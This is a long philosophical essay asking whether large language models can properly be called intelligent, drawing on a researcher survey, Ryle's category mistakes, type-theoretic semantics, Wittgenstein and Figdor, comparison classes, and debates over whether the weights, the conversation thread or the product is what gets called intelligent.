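# Whether language models can be called intelligent: how humans and animals fix the concept, and whether it reaches a new kind of system

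## What the question asks, and what a language model is

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks as its makers want. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on such models. Researchers in computer science, philosophy, psychology and linguistics disagree widely about whether these models are intelligent. A robotics laboratory at Brown University (2026) holds that they "are not truly intelligent" and compares them to very sophisticated calculators for words. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist concluded in *Nature* the same year that generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. Others think "intelligence" is too poorly defined for either side to be right.

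### From text to probabilities, and back to text

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training gradually adjusts the weights, over a huge number of examples, to reduce a measure of error. Most language models use a network design called the transformer, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains for philosophers.

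A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding for "it" starts out the same in every sentence, and the layers of the network then revise it. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes, for every token, a weighted mix of information from the other tokens in view (in a text generator, the earlier ones), with more weight on the more relevant ones. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the embedding for "it" to take up information from "class". Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel, and one may link pronouns to the nouns they refer to while another links verbs to their subjects.

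After the last layer the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If z<sub>k</sub> is the score of token k, its probability is

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

where T, the "temperature", is a number that the operator sets. Suppose the text so far is "To be or not to" and only three continuations are possible: "be" with a score of 4, "act" with 2 and "go" with 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 2 they are about 63%, 23% and 14%, so the unlikely words get more of a chance.

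To produce an answer, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of several paragraphs takes hundreds of such rounds. An operator can instead have the program take the most probable token every time. When the program draws tokens at random, the same question can get a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next, so a single reply is only one sample of the answers by which the model could be judged.

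In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns almost entirely by predicting the next token in a collection of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. The result, called a base model, continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train the model on selected examples of requests and good responses. After that, people rank the model's responses, and training adjusts the weights to make responses like the higher-ranked ones more likely.

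Many products also connect the model to tools. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model continues from. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* says this changes what people are arguing about, because the systems behind some recent mathematical proofs "are no longer LLMs on their own" but work together with programs for formal, step-by-step logic.

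Being trained to predict tokens does not rule out an ability to reason. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. The inference leaves out the later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. They mention an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal states, which made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Its predictions had depended on something like a record of singular and plural, which nobody had programmed into it. This result falls far short of showing that models reason, let alone that they are intelligent, but it does mean that answering those questions requires examining the trained model as well as its training objective.

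### Three uses of the word

When a teacher calls one pupil more intelligent than another, she is talking about a trait in which people differ. Intelligence tests were made to measure such differences. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, by Notes from the Circus, quotes a 1923 article in which the psychologist Edwin Boring defined the measurable trait as "what the tests test". The teacher takes for granted that both pupils can learn, understand and solve problems, so even the pupil with the lower score has some intelligence, whereas a stone has none.

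Someone who asks whether ants are intelligent wants to know whether ants have a certain capacity at all, not how one ant compares with another. "Intelligent" can also describe a single act, such as a chess move. An act can be more or less intelligent than is usual for the person, as when a mediocre player finds an intelligent move or a brilliant woman locks herself out of her house.

People often talk past one another because they switch between these uses. The Brown laboratory points out that ChatGPT can write a sonnet on demand, a task Alan Turing proposed in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and still denies that the system is intelligent. These positions are consistent, because the sonnet may be a clever piece of work while the denial concerns the capacity of the system that produced it. A high score on an examination written for people is also compatible with the denial, because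 the scale was meant for comparing individuals whose capacity nobody had questioned. The question "Are language models intelligent?" is normally about the capacity, though much of the evidence consists of scores and single acts.

### Four reasons for withholding a "yes"

A person who declines to call language models intelligent may think that the claim has a clear meaning and is false, just as "The shop is open" is false when the door is locked. The Brown laboratory appears to take this position, as it treats true intelligence as a definite property that language models do not have.

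Or the truth may be unknown. The number of coins in a jar is either odd or even, but we don't know which until somebody counts them. Someone who thinks of machine intelligence this way expects to learn the answer one day from better experiments or a better view of what happens inside the network.

Examining a hot dog more closely would not settle whether it is a sandwich, because the ordinary concept of a sandwich leaves the case undetermined. People could agree to call it a sandwich or not, but they would be deciding how to use the word rather than discovering a fact. Some people who hesitate over whether language models are intelligent think the ordinary concept of intelligence leaves that question undetermined too.

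Finally, the claim may be ill-formed. "The number seven is green" fails because numbers are not the sort of thing that can have a colour. Philosophers call this a category mistake. The corresponding objection would be that a language model, as a mathematical function or a file of weights, is not the sort of thing that could be intelligent or stupid.

Progress in engineering affects these positions differently. If the claim is false today, a better system could make it true next year. If the claim is unknown, a better test could reveal the answer. But if calling a language model intelligent is like calling a hot dog a sandwich, or like saying that the number seven has a colour, a better system would not make the claim true. A critic who thinks that language models lack the capacity should accept calling them unintelligent, whereas a critic who thinks that calling them intelligent is a category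 mistake should object to "unintelligent" too.

### What researchers said in a survey

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers what they mean by "intelligence" and whether it fits systems such as ChatGPT. The survey offered ten criteria, drawn from a published list of 72 definitions and from other literature, each with a short gloss. Respondents could tick as many as they thought relevant, and 303 completed the survey. They most often chose generalisation, meaning success with new types of data and situations (86%); adaptability, meaning the ability to make sense of new environments or tasks (83%); and reasoning, meaning logical inference (83%). Choices varied little by field or career stage. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 40% expected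 future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent.

The sample was not random. Højer and colleagues sent an open invitation through Bluesky and LinkedIn, academic mailing lists in fields such as machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience, and lists in their own circles. About 240 respondents worked or studied in academia, and most worked in north-western Europe or North America. People interested in the topic were probably more likely to reply. Another 86 people started the form but didn't complete it, and many participants gave up just after the background questions, when the questions about intelligence began. The 29% is therefore only a loose guide to the views of researchers in general.

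It is also hard to tell what the other 71% meant. Respondents could choose from four answers, ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". None of these meant "unknown", "undetermined" or "badly put", so all four reasons for withholding a "yes" ended up under "disagree". The written comments support this. One respondent asked for options such as "unsure" or "it depends". Another rejected the yes-or-no format, saying that no threshold separates the intelligent from the unintelligent. A third thought that intelligence was not a useful concept for assessing people, animals or machines.

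The figures for individual criteria support the same conclusion. Of the core criteria, reasoning was the one respondents most often said current systems lacked, at 59%. Since 71% denied that the systems were intelligent, at least one respondent in nine or so must have denied it without listing reasoning as missing. Some of them may have had consciousness in mind, which 63% listed as missing, although only 35% had called it relevant to intelligence.

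Højer and colleagues also gave respondents a list of living things and machines and asked which were intelligent. Nearly everyone chose human adults. More respondents chose ants than chose chatbots based on language models, and fewer chose amoebas than either. The result for ants seems at odds with the 83% who named logical inference as a criterion, because ants are not known for it. The answers need not be inconsistent, since respondents can consider a criterion relevant without requiring it. But Højer and colleagues concede that a researcher may use the word differently for different kinds of things, and the answers about ants make that a reasonable suspicion.

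Respondents answered between November 2024 and January 2025, and the systems have changed since. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* lists recent achievements of large AI systems, including gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. The researcher in Nautilus describes proofs of problems that had been open for about fifty years. A respondent who answered "no" because the systems could not reason well enough then might answer differently now, though the respondent who saw no threshold would have no reason to.

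### Disagreement about the word itself

People who disagree about language models tend to disagree about the word "intelligence" too, and so may people who agree about the models. The linguist Emily Bender is as unimpressed by language models as the Brown laboratory is, but she also objects to the term "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that it was a marketing term from the start, because John McCarthy coined it for a grant proposal that had to hold together diverse research problems. It now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, match photographs of faces and generate text. She argues that putting them under one name creates the impression of a single thing that learns flexibly, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes. In her view, appealing to human intelligence does not repair the term, because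 that concept is itself ill-defined and rests on race science and on the idea that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. A respondent to the survey by Højer and colleagues made much the same charge, and had ticked some criteria only "under duress".

Bender also explains why people still attribute intelligence to chatbots. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. It could answer "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum was shocked when his secretary, while using the program, asked him to leave the room to give her privacy. On Bender's account, readers make sense of any text by imagining what its author was trying to convey. They do this by reflex, so when a mechanical process produced the text, they imagine a mind that is not there.

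The argument from history counts against using "intelligence" to rank people on a single scale. It is weaker against asking whether a system can reason or adapt, because that question doesn't require ranking anyone. The ELIZA effect, the reflex to attribute a mind to a chatbot, is a good reason to distrust a first impression of one. But that impression could still be correct, so Bender needs a further claim to conclude that no mind is there. She claims that language models, though more complex than ELIZA, are also "only manipulating linguistic form". Millière and Buckner disagree with her here, because they think finding out what a trained model does requires experiments on that model.

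People who are willing to call machines intelligent also mean different things by the word. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which treats intelligence as a quantity on a single scale. Notes from the Circus quotes the remark and objects that nobody has shown intelligence to come in quantities. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject the single scale, but they still speak of AI as intelligent. They expect it to have "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in combinations that don't follow familiar patterns of ability.

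## Whether calling a language model intelligent is a category mistake

Some critics would say that calling a language model intelligent is a category mistake. The term comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he describes a foreigner who visits Oxford, sees the colleges, libraries, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is the way in which the colleges and offices he has already seen work together. In another of Ryle's examples, someone watching cricket for the first time can see who bowls and who keeps wicket, but can't tell whose job it is to supply the team spirit.

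### What Ryle thought "intelligent" describes

Ryle was arguing against the view, which he traced chiefly to Descartes, that a mind is a second thing inside the body and that its hidden workings cause what the body does. He thought philosophers who looked for this second thing were repeating the visitor's mistake. On his account, when we call people clever or silly, we are describing how they act, not guessing at hidden events behind their actions. A clown trips and tumbles on purpose, after much rehearsal, and a clumsy man might fall in just the same way. Spectators admire the clown's tumbling itself, not a second performance in his head, but they admire it as an exercise of skill. A skill is a disposition, which shows in what a person does and would do on many occasions. It is not an event, so a camera can't record it separately from the tumbling.

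He supported this with a regress argument. Suppose an act could be intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. People also plan well or badly, so the planning would need earlier intelligent planning, and so on, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that what distinguishes sensible acts from silly ones is "not their parentage but their procedure". The argument applies to the many language models that now write out steps of reasoning before they answer. The steps may well improve the answer, but they can't make it intelligent just by coming first, since they can be sensible or silly too.

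Ryle also requires more than good performance. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but we call neither intelligent. An intelligent person applies standards as well as meeting them. She notices and corrects her slips, improves on what worked, and learns from other people's examples.

If Ryle is right, a critic makes the same mistake as the visitor to Oxford by looking through a network's layers, finding only arithmetic and concluding that there is no intelligence in it. An enthusiast also makes this mistake by thinking that a fluent reply must have come from something extra inside the machine. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) finds a related mistake in talk of "an artificial intelligence" as a new kind of being. McCarthy's 1955 grant proposal used the phrase to name a research programme, which did not introduce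 any such being. However, this is an objection to calling a language model "an intelligence", not to calling it "intelligent".

It is hard to tell whether Ryle would have allowed that a machine could be intelligent. He writes that we reserve the title "intelligent" for the persons responsible for what the clock and the seal do. If he meant that only persons can be intelligent, nothing we could learn about a language model would affect whether we could call it intelligent. But he may have meant only that the clock and the seal meet standards without applying them. In that case we would need to find out whether a language model notices its errors and learns from examples, and calling it intelligent might be false but would not be a category mistake.

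### A predicate and its domain

Type-theoretic semantics, a branch of formal linguistics, offers a precise way of stating this disagreement. It assigns a type to every expression, much as many programming languages do, and treats a predicate as a function from things of a certain type to propositions:

P : A → Prop

The type A is the domain of the predicate P. If a is of type A, P(a) is a proposition, which may be true or false. Otherwise, P(a) is ill-typed and is not a proposition at all. In *On the Interpretation of Common Nouns*, Chatzikyriakidis and Luo (2017) give "talk" the type Human → Prop and "eat" the type Animal → Prop. "The television ate the cake" is therefore ill-typed, because a television is not an animal.

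A predicate can also apply to things outside its domain if their type is a subtype of the domain. "Talk" takes humans, but "Every student talks" is fine because Student is a subtype of Human. Suppose P takes things of type A, and B is a subtype of A. A function c, called a coercion, maps each thing b of type B to a thing of type A, and P(b) is short for P(c(b)). A computer can always check whether an expression in such a system is well-typed, but it can't always work out whether a well-typed proposition is true.

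Now let "intelligent" be a predicate of type A → Prop, and try three domains.

| Domain A | A person | A crow | A language model | The number seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | well-typed | ill-typed | ill-typed | ill-typed |
| Agents | well-typed | well-typed | well-typed only if it is an agent | ill-typed |
| Anything that maps inputs to outputs | well-typed | well-typed | well-typed | ill-typed |

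*Cognition beyond the human domain* (García Rodríguez, 2020) takes the ordinary domain of psychological predicates, such as "intelligent", to cover humans and other animals, including birds. If the domain were only humans, calling a crow intelligent would be as much a category mistake as calling the number seven intelligent, but hardly anybody talks as if it were.

If the domain is agents, meaning things that act in pursuit of goals, the person and the crow both belong to it. The language model belongs only through a coercion from language models to agents, which requires an argument that a language model is an agent. Even with that argument, "The model is intelligent" might be false. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has written two papers, both listed in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), whose titles begin "AI as agency without intelligence". If that phrase is accurate,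 the sentence is well-typed but false.

If the domain of "intelligent" is everything that turns inputs into outputs, it includes language models. It also includes pocket calculators, though calling one intelligent would presumably be false. Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* comes close to choosing this domain, with a tentative definition that applies to any "system or agent". Even the number seven is excluded only if nobody supplies a coercion that treats it as something with inputs and outputs. Logicians can represent seven as the function that performs any given operation seven times, and under that coercion "Seven is intelligent" would be well-typed too.

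The formal apparatus can't settle whether calling a language model intelligent is a category mistake, because the result depends on the domain, and people choose the domain by what they already think intelligence is. A critic who starts from humans, or from living things, and concludes that the claim is ill-typed has assumed the point in dispute, and so has a defender who starts from everything with inputs and outputs. In an older approach, which goes back to the logician Richard Montague, all nouns and verbs are predicates over a single type of entities, so "The number seven is intelligent" is well-typed but false.

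Ordinary negation causes a problem in a system with many types. If "talk" accepts only humans, "This table talks" is ill-typed, and so is its ordinary negation, even though "Tables do not talk" sounds true. Chatzikyriakidis and Luo therefore add a special negation that can combine a predicate with any object. With it, a critic who thinks that language models fall outside the domain of "intelligent" can consistently say that they are not intelligent, as long as she means it in the sense that tables do not talk. She still can't call them stupid, because "stupid" applies only to things within that domain.

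As well as the domain, we can sometimes choose which type of thing a noun stands for. In "John picked up and mastered three books", the books are both objects and texts. Likewise, a model can take up many gigabytes on a disk and be good at chemistry. Objecting that a model can't be intelligent because it is a file of numbers is therefore no stronger than objecting that a book can't be witty because it is a stack of paper.

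### What is wrong with a category mistake

Philosophers and linguists also disagree about what is wrong with "The number two is blue". The philosopher Ofra Magidor sets out the competing theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, and favours one of them herself. If "The model is intelligent" is a category mistake, the theories have different consequences for that sentence and for its denial, "The model is not intelligent".

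In 1965 Noam Chomsky proposed that category mistakes are ungrammatical. On his account, nouns carry features such as "animate" or "abstract", verbs accept only nouns with the right features, and "Sincerity admires the boy" breaks these rules. Magidor points out that Hebrew has one verb for picking grapes and another for putting on socks. Applying them to dates and gloves produces category mistakes, so the grammar would need one feature just for grapes and another just for socks. Also, "That is green" sounds odd if the speaker means the number two but not if the speaker means a pen, although the grammar is the same in both cases. Similarly, "The author of this reply is intelligent" may be about a person or a program, and its grammar doesn't show which. Vostrikova and Kusliy (2020), in *Grammaticalization of Category Mistake and Natural Language*, count it as an advantage of natural languages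 that they do not mark category mistakes as ungrammatical.

Ryle thought that category mistakes were grammatical but meaningless, and in the 1940s and 1950s most philosophers agreed with him. W. V. Quine did not, and called the view "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If a category mistake is meaningless, so is its denial, and the respondents to the survey by Højer and colleagues who denied that current systems are intelligent would have said something meaningless. The theory also has trouble with context, because "The author of this reply is intelligent" has a meaning before anybody knows who or what the author is. Magidor adds that a theory of meaning has to explain how "is green" and "two" contribute to ordinary sentences such as "The desk is green" and "Two is prime", and a theory that explains this has all it needs to interpret "Two is green". Restricting the domains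 of predicates could block that result, but somebody would have to say what the domains are.

A weaker theory grants that category mistakes have a meaning but denies that they are true or false. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that this leads to a contradiction, given two widely accepted principles:

(T) It is true that p exactly when p.

(F) It is false that p exactly when not p.

Let p be "the model is intelligent", and suppose that p is neither true nor false. Since p is not true, not p follows by (T). Since p is not false, not not p follows by (F), which contradicts not p. Anyone who keeps the theory must therefore give up (T) or (F). Some philosophers are willing to do so because of paradoxes such as "This sentence is false". But on the simplest logics that allow propositions to be neither true nor false, they can also no longer count "Either the model is intelligent or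 it is not" as true.

Category mistakes may instead sound odd because they are so obviously false that nobody has a reason to say them. If so, a critic who says that calling the model intelligent is a category mistake and a critic who says it is just false agree that "The model is not intelligent" is true. But "2 + 2 = 5" is also obviously false, and it doesn't sound odd in the same way. Obvious falsehood also can't explain why "The number two isn't green" sounds as odd as the sentence it denies, since on this view it is true.

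Magidor's preferred theory explains denials better. Both "George stopped smoking" and "George hasn't stopped smoking" presuppose that George used to smoke. "Green" may likewise presuppose that the thing described has a colour, which would make it equally odd to assert and to deny that the number two is green. "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" sounds better because the first half supplies what the second half presupposes.

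The linguist Nicholas Asher thinks that predicates presuppose that their subject belongs to a general type, which for "intelligent" might be "animal" or "agent". Magidor disagrees. If "prime" presupposed that its subject was a number, calling a polynomial prime should always sound like a category mistake. But it doesn't when a mathematician has first said that polynomials, as well as numbers, are prime or composite. She concludes that "prime" presupposes only that its subject is either prime or composite. By the same reasoning, a programmer can say that programs, as well as animals, are clever or stupid, and then call a particular program clever. A listener may disagree but will understand the claim. On this view, "intelligent" presupposes only that its subject can do something more or less intelligently, whatever it is made of.

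Whether a sentence sounds like a category mistake can depend on what the listener assumes. "The priest is pregnant" can sound like one to people who assume that all priests are men, and like ordinary news to people who know of a church that ordains women. So if "The model is intelligent" sounds absurd to somebody, that is evidence of what she assumes, which may or may not be correct.

Denials also provide a rough test. It is strange to say "The number seven is not intelligent", but not to say "ChatGPT is not intelligent". The Brown laboratory says almost exactly that, and other people offer evidence against it. So English speakers generally do not treat the claim that ChatGPT is intelligent as they treat claims about the colours of numbers. A critic can reply that her denial rejects a word and not a fact, as "Jill is not happy, she is elated" does. That reply is less plausible from people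 who support their denial by listing mistakes that ChatGPT makes.

### Whether the word belongs only to living things

The best case for a category mistake comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In section 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he writes that we can say something has sensations, sees or is blind, or is conscious or unconscious only if it is a living human being or resembles and behaves like one. He makes a similar remark about thinking in section 360, with machines as the example. We learn to use "see" from the way people and animals look at things, follow them with their eyes and bump into them in the dark. A stone does none of this, so neither "sighted" nor "blind" applies to it.

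In 2003, the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker used this idea to criticize neuroscientists who write that the brain believes, decides and interprets. They argue that the person does these things, and that these words make sense only when applied to the whole animal, not to a part of it. On their view, saying that the brain fails to decide is just as senseless as saying that it decides.

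A language model is not a part of an animal, so their complaint about parts and wholes doesn't apply directly to it. Wittgenstein's remark does, but it allows for things that resemble human beings and behave like them, and resemblance comes in degrees and in different respects. A language model has no eyes to follow a moving object and no limb to nurse, so little in its behaviour could be described as seeing or being in pain. But the marks of intelligence that Ryle lists, such as correcting slips and learning from examples, can appear in written text. The charge of a category mistake is therefore considerably stronger against "The model is in pain" than against "The model is intelligent".

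Figdor (2018), in *Pieces of Mind*, rejects the assumption behind such arguments, that human cognition is the standard for everything else. Scientists now write in peer-reviewed journals that fruit flies make decisions, neurons have preferences and bacteria converse. In *1. The Problem*, a blog post introducing the book, Figdor argues that such verbs are literal and refer to the same capacities in humans and non-humans, a position she calls Literalism. According to the review of *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she reaches this position by ruling out the alternatives, that the scientists are talking nonsense, using metaphors or using the words in a special technical sense. She thinks the appeal to metaphor begs the question because it assumes that the ordinary meaning excludes non-humans.

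Figdor takes the technical view more seriously than any other rival to her own. On this view, a fruit fly literally "decides", but the word refers to something less than human deciding. Fruit flies' choices fit the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option, and psychologists use the same model for people. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor asks for a reason to separate the two cases that doesn't come down to our being human. She compares the view to calling the mantis shrimp's vision inferior to ours when it is merely different.

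Figdor's argument gives less support for calling language models intelligent than it may seem to. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she insists that Literalism is about how to interpret the new statements and that all of them could turn out to be false. She says that the present restriction to biology is "empirical, not conceptual or logical", and that advances in AI may end it. But she also allows that some psychological words will never get a scientific reference, just as orichalcum, a metal of ancient legend, never got a place in the periodic table. "Intelligence" could be one of these words, as Bender's complaints about it suggest. Figdor's examples are also mostly verbs, and a slime mould might literally decide without deciding intelligently.

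The reviewer also finds a gap in the elimination. A capacity could be fully cognitive and related to the human one without being the same or a weaker version of it, and comparative psychologists widely accept such varieties across species. If language models have a capacity like that, someone who calls them intelligent and someone who denies it may be talking about different properties. Another reviewer of the book, Smortchkova, explains in *Pieces of Mind* that psychological words for plants and neurons might look like category mistakes because plants and neurons lack the complexity of human agents. But complexity comes in degrees, and scientists can investigate it. A lack of it would be a reason to think the claims were false, but it is hard to see why it should make them senseless.

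The two sides disagree about whether the familiar range of a psychological word is part of its meaning or only a list of where we have found the capacity so far. Wittgenstein's remark suits words that we tie closely to the body. For "intelligent", the evidence favours Figdor, since people already apply the word to birds, whose bodies and brains are very unlike ours, and change their minds about particular species when they learn what the animals can do. Critics of language models seldom keep to the stricter view themselves. When they say "It only predicts the next token", they use a psychological verb, and whether neurons can "predict" is one of the questions Figdor discusses. A critic may reply that "predict" here just means assigning probabilities, but she must then explain why "reason" or "intelligent" could not acquire a technical meaning too.

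One can object to describing language models with words like "believes" and "thinks" without calling the words nonsense. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan accepts that researchers may use "belief" or "reasoning" as shorthand for well-defined mechanisms, provided that nobody takes the words to mean more than that. He thinks this is no longer safe because the systems are so convincing, and that "believes" and "thinks" obscure the mechanism and encourage people to see the systems as human. He is objecting that the words mislead people, which they could hardly do in this way if the sentences containing them were meaningless.

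### Intelligent compared with what

"Intelligent" is also a word of degree, like "tall" or "expensive", and such words usually need a comparison class, the group against which we judge. A collie that learns a command after five repetitions may be intelligent for a dog. A ten-year-old child who needs five repetitions to learn the same command is not intelligent for a child. In a simple formal account, "x is intelligent for a C" is true when

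m(x) > s(C)

where m(x) is x's degree of intelligence and s(C) is the standard for the class C.

Western University observes that we usually compare humans with humans, humans with animals, or animals with each other. These habits don't settle what we should compare a language model with. The best language model is, by definition, intelligent for a language model. Whether a model is intelligent compared with people depends on which people, since it might do better than most adults on a legal question and worse than most lawyers. Almost any language model is intelligent compared with a pocket calculator. An engineer who says that a new model is intelligent and a lawyer who says that it isn't may both be right if the engineer is comparing it with last year's models and the lawyer with his colleagues.

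Adding a comparison class to a category mistake doesn't make it meaningful. "Seven is intelligent for a number" is no better than "Seven is intelligent", because numbers have no degrees of intelligence to compare. "Intelligent for a language model" sounds normal, which suggests that people place language models somewhere on the scale of intelligence, though "smart for a thermostat" sounds normal too, and "smart" there may mean only that the device runs on a program.

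Some words of degree need no comparison class. A towel is wet if it has any appreciable water on it, however wet other towels are. "Intelligent" may work the same way when we ask whether ants are intelligent at all, so that they only have to meet a low minimum standard. If so, someone who asks whether language models are intelligent at all and then compares them with a good doctor has changed the question. Some of the survey respondents who called ants intelligent but not chatbots may have done something similar, holding only the chatbots to a human standard because they write like people.

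The formula also assumes that a single number can stand for x's intelligence. Suppose a model scores 9 out of 10 for recalling facts and 2 for planning, while a person scores 5 and 6. If both abilities count equally, each averages 5.5. If recall makes up 70% of the total, the model leads by 6.9 to 5.3, and if planning makes up 70%, the person leads by 5.7 to 4.1. Further testing of either would not tell us which weights to use. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" has this kind of uneven profile, and some pluralists about intelligence call any ranking across such different systems itself a category error. Comparing the model and the person on planning alone avoids the problem of weights, but it shows only which of them plans better.

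## What is being called intelligent: architecture, weights, character or product

Comparing "the model" with a person also assumes that we know what "the model" refers to. "GPT-6 Astra", a model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026, can mean a file of weights, whatever is answering a particular user, or part of a service that people pay for. These last for different lengths of time and only some of them learn, so "intelligent" may be true of one and false of another.

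### Why the question rarely comes up for people

When a pupil solves an equation, people don't ask which part of her is intelligent. The same pupil, with one brain in one body, learned algebra last month, solves the equation today and remembers it tomorrow, so anyone who calls the learner intelligent is also describing the one who solves the equation.

The engineer Eric Drexler points out in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that we use "intelligence" for two different abilities. We call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. A child may have few skills but pick up new ones quickly, while an adult with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories, may have great expertise but learn nothing. In most people learning and acting go together, but AI developers usually separate them. They train a network by changing its weights, then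 stop training and run many copies of it.

So "Does it learn?" has different answers for different candidates.

| Candidate | What it does | How long it lasts | Whether it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer design | Specifies how the parts of a network connect | As long as engineers use it | No, though engineers revise it |
| Trained weights | Determine how the network responds to a text | Until somebody deletes the last copy | Only during training |
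| One running conversation | Produces replies from a growing text | Until the user stops | Uses earlier messages, but leaves the weights unchanged |
| Character | Gives the replies a recognisable manner and set of values | A few replies, or many conversations | Depends on whether it is part of one conversation or of the model |
| Product | Connects a model to users, stored memory and tools | Often years, through several models | Yes, if it saves information or the company replaces the weights |

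### The design and the weights

The transformer design is the weakest candidate. An untrained transformer produces gibberish, and developers have used the same basic design for both poor and excellent models. Calling the design intelligent praises the engineers who thought of it, like calling the design of a bridge clever.

The weights are a better candidate, because they account for much of the difference between a poor model and an excellent one. But the philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), asks what is answering when somebody types a message to a chatbot, and he rules out the model, meaning the mathematical function that the design and weights define. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons. The function is abstract and could exist without any computer running it. It doesn't change during a conversation.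 And a running model behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description of its character fits. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives a simpler version of the first reason, which is that weights are just numbers and numbers don't compute anything.

These are good reasons to deny that we talk to the weights, but weaker reasons to deny that the weights are intelligent. A sleeping mathematician is intelligent because of what she would do if awake, and the weights likewise determine what a computer would do if it ran them. Someone who says "Astra is intelligent" may also mean it the way a dog trainer means "The border collie is intelligent". The trainer is right if individual collies learn well, even though the breed itself doesn't learn anything. Similarly, the sentence about Astra may be true because of what happens when computers run the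 model.

Inconsistent behaviour matters less for intelligence than for belief. A model that plays a physician in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in another has no settled opinions about medicine, but it might do algebra equally well in both. But if intelligence requires continued learning, the weights fall short, because they stay fixed after training and anything new the system takes in has to be stored elsewhere.

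### One running conversation

The thing answering is hard to equate with a particular computer, because one computer often processes many conversations at the same time, and several computers may share a single conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who imagines one step of a conversation running in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas.

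Chalmers concludes that we talk to a thread, the series of stretches of processing that make up a conversation. Whenever the service sends the conversation to another computer, it sends the history along, and the program there continues from that history. According to Congdon, Chalmers calls the link between one stretch and the next roughly a "memory" relation and allows a thread to continue even when the service switches models, as some versions of GPT-5 do from one message to the next.

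Chalmers says that a thread has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which means only that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. He doesn't claim that it has a mind. He calls these states "cheap", because even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. It behaves as if it believed that the apartment had a certain shape and wanted to cover the floor. Congdon complains that most of the argument about threads would still work if ELIZA, the chatbot from 1966, replaced GPT-5. He is right, so identifying what answers us doesn't tell us whether it is intelligent.

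Birch denies that anything lasts through the conversation. On his view, each step is a separate event, connected to the one before only by the written record. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at each visit, with each doctor reading the previous doctor's notes.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than a written record connects the steps. As the network processes each token, it stores intermediate results, which the attention mechanism uses when it processes later tokens. If there are 100 previous tokens, 8 attention heads in each of the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, can draw on each of them. One prediction therefore has 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information looks like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found a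 representation of "rabbit" before Claude had written the first word of the new line, which ended with "rabbit".

A second computer running the same weights can rebuild these stored results from the transcript almost exactly. A different model would compute different results, and might finish the rhyme with "habit" instead. So Beckmann and Butlin think that if there are minds here at all, a new one begins when the service switches models, even though Chalmers's thread continues. Congdon expects that a program could alternate between two companies' models at every token and still produce coherent text, though he hasn't tried it. If two models solved a problem this way, the solution couldn't be credited to either model alone.

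Birch could answer that the stored results add no continuity of their own if the transcript and the weights are enough to rebuild everything. This is a fair point about where the information comes from, but his second doctor differs from the first in education and habits, whereas the second computer runs the same weights. Keeling and Street argue that if the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, the patient would presumably have the same doctor in every way that matters psychologically.

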